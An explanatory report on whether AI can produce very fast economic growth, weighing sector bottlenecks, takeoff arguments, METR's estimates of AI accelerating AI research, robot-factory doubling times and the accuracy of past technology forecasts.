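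The models also differ in how ideas spread. Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so AI research does not especially speed up further AI research. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises this assumption and the omission of any incentive to aim research at bottlenecks. If hospital staff become the scarcest resource in the economy, inventors will have a strong incentive to build machines that can do hospital work, because a successful one would make them a fortune. This is a strong objection, although a large reward doesn't guarantee an invention. Strawberry growers, for example, have had good reasons to want a picking robot for decades.

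Research also needs physical inputs. Jones and Tonetti assume that research draws on the same goods as everything else. This is probably too pessimistic for software, where researchers mostly need computers, but it is more realistic for medicines or batteries, which need laboratories, animals or test equipment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even software research depends on computing power for experiments and data for training, and that slow growth in either could slow progress.

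### What more AI researchers could do

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat more AI research capacity as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Running more copies of an AI system gets more work done but doesn't let the system do any task it couldn't do before.

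In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring a huge number of engineers, because they have to find, install and test an improvement before they can build on it. AI researchers face the same problem when one experiment depends on the result of another. They also have to avoid duplicating work, which is harder if they are copies of one system and have the same ideas.

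Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. Better simulators or better ways to coordinate AI agents raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as research capacity, the usual result holds and growth explodes without delay. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI raises the growth rate but doesn't keep raising it. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but stresses that hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast the ceiling rises.

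Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, looks at individual fields, such as cancer drugs or software design. Progress in a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks hold back the field. A small improvement in a field's AI and other machines speeds up research only in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20 percent of spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up research by about 2 percent. As machines improve further, their share of spending falls and each improvement matters less.

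Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. Suppose people do all the research in a field, and AI then becomes infinitely good at a share $\gamma$ of the tasks. With the same budget and wages, his model implies that research speeds up by this factor:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

If AI takes over half the tasks, research becomes 2.7 times as fast with σ at 0.3 and four times as fast with σ at 0.5. If it takes over nine-tenths, research becomes 27 and 100 times as fast, respectively. The gains are large for a model about bottlenecks because the field can spend its whole budget on people for the remaining tasks.

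Trammell's objection matters here because a drug company couldn't shorten a two-year follow-up by moving its chemists to the trial team. The formula fits software much better than medicine. Benjamin Jones also warns of "double bottlenecks", because even a field that advances very quickly may supply only a small part of what the economy needs.

### A test with two sectors

A simple example can test the claim that bottlenecks only delay growth. Suppose 85 percent of the economy (by spending) starts growing by 20 percent a year because of AI. The other 15 percent, the approximate share of the four sectors, grows by 2 percent a year until AI transforms it after $T$ years. From then on it also grows by 20 percent. No workers move between the two parts. If σ is 0.5 and both parts start at 1, total output is:

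$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.15}{S} + \dfrac{0.85}{F}}$$

$S$ is the output of the slow part and $F$ is the output of the fast part. The last two columns below show how much later the economy reaches any given high level of output than if everything had grown by 20 percent from the start.

| Slow part transformed after | Growth in the year before, σ = 0.5 | Growth in the year before, σ = 0.3 | Lasting delay, σ = 0.5 | Lasting delay, σ = 0.3 |
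|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 11% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 11% | 4% | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 20 years | 5% | 2% | 8.5 years | 13.4 years |
| 30 years | 3% | 2% | 16.6 years | 22.3 years |

In this example the slow part only delays growth, and the delay is always shorter than $T$. If AI takes ten years to transform hospitals, farms, power and transport, the economy ends up less than five years behind. This supports the view that bottlenecks will matter little in the long run.

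It doesn't support forecasts of very fast growth during a particular decade. Until year $T$, an economy that AI will eventually transform completely looks exactly like one whose slow part never changes. If $T$ is 20 years and σ is 0.3, growth falls from 17 percent at the start to 4 percent by the tenth year and 2 percent by the twentieth. A forecast of 20 percent growth throughout the 2030s would be badly wrong, even if growth reached that rate later.

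The example also leaves out changes in investment. Over 20 years, the fast part's output grows 38-fold, but its prices fall so far that its revenue rises by only about 70 percent with σ at 0.5, and falls by 99 percent with σ at 0.3. Few investors would fund 20 years of rapid improvement for those returns, so the fast part would probably slow down long before AI reached the rest. Their money would go to whatever was scarce, which would shorten $T$ wherever lack of money was the obstacle. More money could pay for robots and for training electricians, but it might do little to speed up a lawsuit over a transmission line or a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

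A permanent cap on growth requires something that AI never transforms and nothing else can replace. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for several decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. These would limit growth to very different degrees. If only people played football while everything else became cheap, tickets would cost more and some fans would watch something else. But families can't easily find a substitute for a carer, so care could take a growing share of spending for as long as only people can provide it.

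## Could very capable AI get round the bottlenecks?

Drug trials, transmission lines and elderly care hold back growth in models where AI has to work through existing companies, equipment and rules. Some people expect a fast takeoff, in which human-level AI leads to far more capable AI, or to its economic effects, within months or a few years. They think AI could get round these bottlenecks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that it could not.

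### The case for speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, the adoption of those products. Diffusion sometimes happens only after changes to laws or to the way firms work. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and persuading law firms to use the tool (diffusion).

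Narayanan and Kapoor think invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own speed limit. Invention needs computing power, and researchers who will leave a popular idea for an unpopular one. For decades the field neglected neural networks, on which today's AI depends. Innovation is slow where developers can't simulate a task and mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated rounds of better software and better data, but this took over two decades because every round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Diffusion can't go faster than people and institutions change how they work.

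These limits are tightest where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on doctors noticing the problem first.

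These bottlenecks could persist even if AI progress doesn't slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They exclude military AI from their argument and give no probabilities for their claims.

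### Takeoff inside AI companies

One reply is that AI could become extremely powerful before hospitals or farms have done much with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, made this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Under a common definition at the time, a takeoff was slow if world output doubled within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, so anyone using this definition would expect growth that fast well before the most dangerous AI.

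Kokotajlo objected that faster growth is an effect of more capable AI and may come years after it. Firms have to design products, build factories and compete with incumbents that have already paid for theirs. The first human-level AI might cost $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is too much for most jobs but affordable for a government. He cited European conquest as a precedent, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850.

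*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most in the group's scenario. AI companies are lightly regulated and know how to use their own products, so most of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits hardly apply to them.

Recent evidence supports that part of the argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. On mostly software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has reached up to 27 hours and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

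METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The first estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

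METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't check that conclusion.

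AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If only the software side has accelerated, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of software progress depends on the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

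Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI explains less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and allowing for this cuts AI's share to below half. Tadepalli's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. With those exponents, progress 2.5 times as fast requires researchers to work 5.3 times as fast if computing power stays on its old path, but only 3 times as fast if the company has twice that much computing power.

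The dispute affects what METR's finding implies about weak links. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour alone rules out the strongest bottleneck views among economists. Under the fixed-input formula for weak links, if computing power makes up half the cost of research and stays on its old path, even unlimited labour can speed up research by only about 1.3 times with σ at 0.3, and 2 times with σ at 0.5. An acceleration of two to three times would therefore mean that σ in software research is at least 0.5, unless much of the acceleration came from extra computing power, as Tadepalli argues. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

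This evidence makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself out of date. It counts much less against their claim about the economy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check than in programming and mathematics, and much of the work in a hospital or planning office is hard to check.

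An AI company using its own models faces few bottlenecks except capital, mainly chips and the electricity to run them. It has its own data, needs few workers and mostly doesn't need a regulator's permission. If Kokotajlo is right that GDP is a late signal of AI progress, weak GDP growth in 2028 would be no evidence that AI had stalled. That defends forecasts about AI, but it makes a forecast of early GDP growth harder to believe. For the economy to be 32 percent larger by 2030, the other sectors would still have to change.

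### Hiring AI instead of installing it

Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit of electric motors. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on like any new employee. It would use the firm's existing email, documents and software, and take instructions from a manager. Aschenbrenner thought AI's economic effect could then arrive suddenly, because firms that had not bothered to fit weaker AI into their work could skip straight to the stronger kind.

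AI Futures Project bases a similar argument on how professionals already use chatbots. It cites studies in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these professionals did not wait for their institutions' approval. This is a good answer to the example of the sepsis tool, which a hospital had to buy and connect to its records before anyone could use it.

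However, the figures include people who use AI only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That objection holds for political influence but less so for output, and even by the spring of 2026 workers were using generative AI for only 6.3 percent of their hours.

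*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that diffusion may be slow but disputes the usual comparisons. It argues that AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years, than with personal computers. Those products spread quickly largely because people could adopt them without their employer's help, so they are a better guide to how many people will use AI than to how firms will reorganise. The paper's point about software is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that products built on AI would still need a great deal of hand-written code, but a year later Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90 percent of its own code.

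Firms can also reorganise office work quickly when they have to. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7 percent of paid days in 2019 and about 60 percent in May 2020. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman calculated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46 percent of wages. This is a rough guide to how many whole jobs an AI remote worker could take over. It is close to the 50 percent of work that AI can affect in the extreme scenario, though that figure also includes some tasks from jobs that people can't do entirely from home.

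A remote worker also has to be reliable. If AI gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only 61 percent of the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. Checking its own work helps AI a great deal, but for now an AI remote worker also needs a manager who knows what to ask for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

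Even if a person managed it, AI of this kind would avoid much of the delay from reorganising, and the office would need no new machines. It would still need access to the firm's records and would have to learn things nobody has written down, though it could ask colleagues, as a new employee would. It wouldn't remove the need for a licence. In most states, for example, a hospital couldn't let an AI doctor prescribe.

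### New firms in place of old ones

AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious. Aggressive firms will set the pace for the whole economy only if they take customers from cautious ones. New firms that run mainly on AI might do so, since they would have no old departments to close or staff to retrain.

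This happened in American retail during the 1990s. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C.J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing less productive ones. But replacement can be slow even when the newcomer has a clear advantage. Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and became the largest American retailer around 1990.

The data on new firms are mixed. New firms fell from about 13 percent of American employers around 1980 to about 8 percent in the 2010s. Applications to start a business then rose from 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2023, but most of these businesses never hire anyone, and the rise began before AI could have caused it.

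In a typical year, brand-new firms employ about 2 percent of workers. If AI ran every firm founded from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, and those firms gained share at that rate, they would make up about 7 percent of the economy. To reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent of work through entry alone, new firms would have to gain share about four times as fast as usual. An AI-run firm with three employees might produce more than a typical firm of that size, so the gap may be smaller than these employment figures imply. Even so, entry would have to speed up after slowing for decades.

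The decline in entry is part of a wider argument that the economy is short of implementation rather than ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines powerful AI as a country of geniuses, and in standard growth theory more researchers should mean more growth. Yet Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth stayed weak. The usual explanation, which many models of automated research assume, is that ideas are getting harder to find. If that is right, the economy needs a vast number of extra researchers, which AI could supply.

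Teresa Fort and colleagues tested this explanation with more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms got at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that the link between a firm's ideas and its growth stayed fairly stable. But the growth that all firms shared, regardless of their ideas, had fallen. They don't identify the cause. The Economic Innovation Group suggests that ideas now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest, that the labour force is growing more slowly, and that large firms use political connections to protect themselves.

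This result should lower expectations of what AI-run research would do for GDP, but it isn't conclusive. Fort and colleagues rely partly on patents, and a firm can file more patents without having better ideas. AI might also remove some of the obstacles. Copying a rival's methods is mostly cognitive work, and a small firm with good AI may find it much easier, though AI can do less about a large firm's political connections.

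A new firm doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out or persuade an existing workforce, so it avoids two of the four constraints almost completely. It may have less data than its established rivals, which hold the customer records. Regulation often protects those rivals. AI-run firms could enter advertising, software or bookkeeping with little more than a website, but about 35 states require official permission to open or expand certain health care facilities, and most American households can't choose which company's wires deliver their electricity.

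### Factories that build robots

AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it requires new robots and refitted factories, but thinks they can be overcome. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought set out how AI might do this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, the robots and factories together could build a copy of themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

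The time it takes the robot economy to double depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the value of what its factories and robots produce in a year, divided by what they are worth, and let $s$ be the share of that output that goes into building more of them. If new factories open $L$ years after the old ones produce the parts, and nothing wears out, the growth rate $g$ satisfies:

$$g = s\,p\,e^{-gL}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

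The delay matters because the parts for today's new factories were made $L$ years ago, when the economy was smaller. The table assumes that $p$ is 1, which means that factories and robots produce output worth as much as they are every year.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time, no delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |

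A value of 1 for $p$ is optimistic but not absurd. Each year, American businesses produce output worth roughly two-thirds of the value of their equipment, buildings and software, although they need human workers to do so. Even in the slowest case in the table, growth is about 15 percent a year. So if robots can do all the physical work, the extreme growth rates in some forecasts are arithmetically possible for the part of the economy that robots run.

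That part would start very small. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 22 times that rate, or about four and a half doublings. If each doubling takes 1.6 years, reaching that rate would take about seven years. *AI 2027* gets there much sooner by converting existing car factories, which avoids most of the early doublings but requires the factories' owners to stop making cars.

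Materials also limit the pace. A humanoid robot needs roughly 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets for its motors. Twelve million robots a year would use about 36,000 tonnes, around a seventh of current world production, and three more doublings of robot output would use all of it. China makes about 90 percent of these magnets and began restricting exports in 2025. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but these are somewhat heavier and less powerful. Opening new mines is slower, taking about 16 years on average from discovery to production. The problem is how quickly anyone can build the mines, power plants and chip factories that the robot factories depend on. There is no shortage of resources in principle, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use.

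Robots would end the shortage of workers, and new factories would be built alongside the old ones, without waiting for existing equipment to wear out. But the factories would still need permits and grid connections. The robots would also have to learn to handle physical objects, and good data for this are scarce. The argument for an industrial explosion is therefore worth taking seriously for the late 2030s and after, but it only weakly supports forecasts of such growth by 2030.

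### When rules change quickly

Governments can remove many delays if they are determined enough. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. The FDA still wanted a large trial, and Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in theirs. They saved time by overlapping stages that companies normally run one after another. The American government also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

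The trial itself produced a clear result in under four months because so many people were catching the disease. Few other trials can produce one that quickly, but a government can still remove much of the waiting between steps.

Telehealth changed even faster. In March 2020 Medicare dropped most of its limits on paying for remote appointments. Remote visits rose from 0.1 percent of its patients' primary care visits in February to 43.5 percent in April. Doctors and patients already had phones and computers, so the payment limits had been almost the only obstacle. But Congress keeps renewing the new rules for limited periods, and they lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

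The Second World War is the precedent for converting factories. American plants built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year on average. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, and three years later the plant was completing about one bomber an hour. Real GDP grew 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, faster than in the last year of the extreme scenario.

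So growth at that speed is possible in a large, rich economy, at least for three years. But about one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Most of the extra output went to the armed forces. The economic historian Alexander Field found that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, because firms had to learn to make unfamiliar products with whatever materials they could get. An AI boom would need productivity to rise sharply while industry went through a similar upheaval.

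Competition between states can loosen rules without an emergency. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's driverless test cars in December 2016, the company moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian, and Arizona suspended the tests. A place that relaxes its rules first also tends to have the first accident, and may then tighten them again.

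High stakes have often led governments to tighten rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading seems to have contributed, and regulators introduced new curbs, including automatic halts to trading. In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). These are the country's two largest school districts, and they acted when AI was more capable than ever, which counts against the expectation that rules will give way as AI improves.

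AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, and cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. AI could draft new rules and clear backlogs of applications. But it might also help opponents of a power line write better objections, which courts would still have to hear.

In both 1942 and 2020, people could see that delay was causing deaths. Governments could feel a similar urgency about AI if they thought a rival country was about to overtake them, and they would probably start with weapons, power plants and factories. They have less reason to hurry with prescriptions or classrooms, where a mistake hurts an identifiable person and hardly anyone notices the harm caused by waiting.

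## How accurate have forecasts of each kind been?

A sector check is itself a forecast, and people who know a sector well have made some bad ones. Geoffrey Hinton was too optimistic about AI in radiology, and several companies were too optimistic about driverless taxis. Energy specialists were too pessimistic about solar power year after year.

### Solar power

The main scenarios in the IEA's yearly outlook assume that governments follow their existing or announced policies. The agency doesn't call these scenarios forecasts, but many readers treat them as forecasts. The projections below come from Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

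| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IEA, 2010: 294 GW of solar installed worldwide by 2030 | Over 3,000 GW by mid-2026 |
| IEA, 2018: 90 GW of new solar a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019: at most 120–125 GW a year until 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020 |
| IEA, 2025: about 540 GW a year until 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The 605 GW figure is the IEA's own count, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) gives a higher industry count of 664 GW. SolarPower Europe also expects installations to fall temporarily in 2026, so the latest IEA projection may look more accurate for a year or two.

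According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the older projections all went wrong in the same way. Each outlook started from the latest actual figure and kept yearly installations roughly flat. A year later, the agency raised the starting point and projected roughly flat installations again.

The IEA defended its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Annual installations had grown by 27 percent a year and reached 97 GW in 2017. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The IEA doubted this because the plans of the United States, the EU, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. It also expected each new panel to be worth less as midday electricity became plentiful. It warned that without more ambitious policies, the market "may stagnate or decline".

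The trend that the IEA doubted gives 656 GW for 2025, between the two counts of what the world installed. The obstacles were real, and in 2020 installations were about a third below the trend. But the agency treated policy as fixed even though falling costs were changing it. Its own article mentions that China had raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 GW to 105 GW in eight years.

The same specialists forecast totals much more accurately. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer checked every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that projections of the world's total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. Both can be true because solar started so small. Even after its growth, it supplies only a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity.

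### Systematic tests of expert forecasts

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a 23 percent drop, while costs fell by 80 percent. Solar could be unrepresentative, so broader studies would be better evidence.

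Many of the models behind these projections did include Wright's law, under which costs fall as producers gain experience:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

$C$ is the cost of a unit, $Q$ is the total number produced, and $w$ sets how fast producers learn. If each doubling of $Q$ cuts the cost by 20 percent, a tenfold increase roughly halves it. Lower costs attract more buyers, which raises $Q$ further. But the modellers added minimum costs and limits on how fast panels could be installed, partly to stop this loop from producing implausible results. Each of these constraints made the projection more pessimistic, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums.

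Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law without those limits. Earlier studies they cite tested the method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts, each using only the data available at a given past date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues also point out that the costs of most technologies hardly fall. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecast of no improvement will therefore be right for most technologies but badly wrong for a few important ones.

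*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models. The models came closer to actual 2019 costs for five of six energy technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The experts' ranges were too narrow and missed the true cost more often. Both methods underestimated progress for most of the technologies. The comparison covered ten years at most, and the six technologies are related, so it is weaker evidence about hospitals or lorries.

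Some forecast error comes from old data. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares about 570 scenarios from 13 climate models with its own forecasts. In 85 percent of the scenarios, renewables cost more than in its median forecast, probably because the modellers started from out-of-date prices. AI prices and abilities change faster than those of solar panels, so a sector study from 2024 may already have this problem.

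### GATE's forecast for 2027

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho confirm that the model produces this figure but say it is extremely unlikely to prove correct. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund projected growth of 3.2 percent for 2027. At that rate, the world economy would take between six and seven years to grow by 23 percent.

GATE's default run puts far more money into AI in 2025 than companies actually invested. Allowing for investors' doubts and for benefits that AI companies can't capture lowers the amount only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. The overestimate illustrates what can happen when a model leaves out steps, but it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction, because Epoch AI recommends the model for studying general patterns of automation and describes its numbers as much less reliable. GATE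 could be roughly right about a later decade in which companies do invest on that scale, but its first year is too far from what happened for the model to be a guide to 2027.

In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin each put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand. Fradkin cited housing and clinical trials among his reasons. Benzell pointed out that for the average to rise so much, output would have to rise very fast even among people who mine ore by hand or clean houses.

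### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it made dated predictions. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress on the measurable items ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

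| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65 percent pace comes from averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent.

The newest evidence on capability is mixed. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is close, at about twice as fast, though it has a wide range and measures something slightly different. Task length is well behind. A forecast at the scenario's speed was that AI would complete three-week programming tasks (120 working hours) 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure for public models is 27 hours at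 50 percent reliability. Even if task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, reaching 120 hours at 50 percent would take almost eight months, and reaching it at 80 percent would take longer. Companies' unreleased models may be further along.

One of the graders commented in Second Thoughts that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations have nearly caught up with it. Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected a top score of 88 percent on the same programming test by the end of 2025, but the best actual score was 81 percent. AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what they expected.

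That is evidence against the assumption that spending on AI must lag behind its abilities. However, $20 billion is less than 0.1 percent of American GDP, and it measures what customers paid, not how much more they produced. The scenario's large economic claims, including rapid GDP growth and a million robots a month, concern the end of 2027 and 2028, so they can't be checked yet.

### What economists and AI specialists disagree about

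Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and others what would happen to American economic growth if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. The groups' median answers differed less than you would expect from the public debate.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 3.7% | 4.0% |
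| AI company and policy staff | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for 84 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for 0.3 percent. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists was therefore about economic effects, and the proportion for 2050 was about the same.

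Those effects include everything that shapes how a capable AI system affects GDP, such as adoption, investment, new jobs and political reactions, and the survey did not measure each separately. But in their written answers, economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason for modest growth.

The 98 percent figure is probably too high. Two economists who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined quite different robots, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree mainly about AI capability. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. The first forecast date is 2030, so the accuracy of these forecasts can't be checked yet.

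### Two opposite errors

Suppose a change can happen by several routes, and each route consists of steps that follow one another. If step $k$ on route $r$ takes $t_{rk}$ years, the delay is the total for the quickest route:

$$T = \min_r \sum_k t_{rk}$$

Specialists who list obstacles tend to add up the steps their sector goes through now. Their total can be correct for those steps and still overstate the delay if a new technology avoids some of them. In 2000 Kenya had about one fixed telephone line for every hundred people. A careful study of the obstacles to expanding phone service would have covered copper cable, the state telephone company and the cost of reaching villages. Mobile phones avoided most of these, and by 2012 Kenya had well over 50 mobile subscriptions for every hundred people. A list of today's sectors also leaves out industries that don't exist yet.

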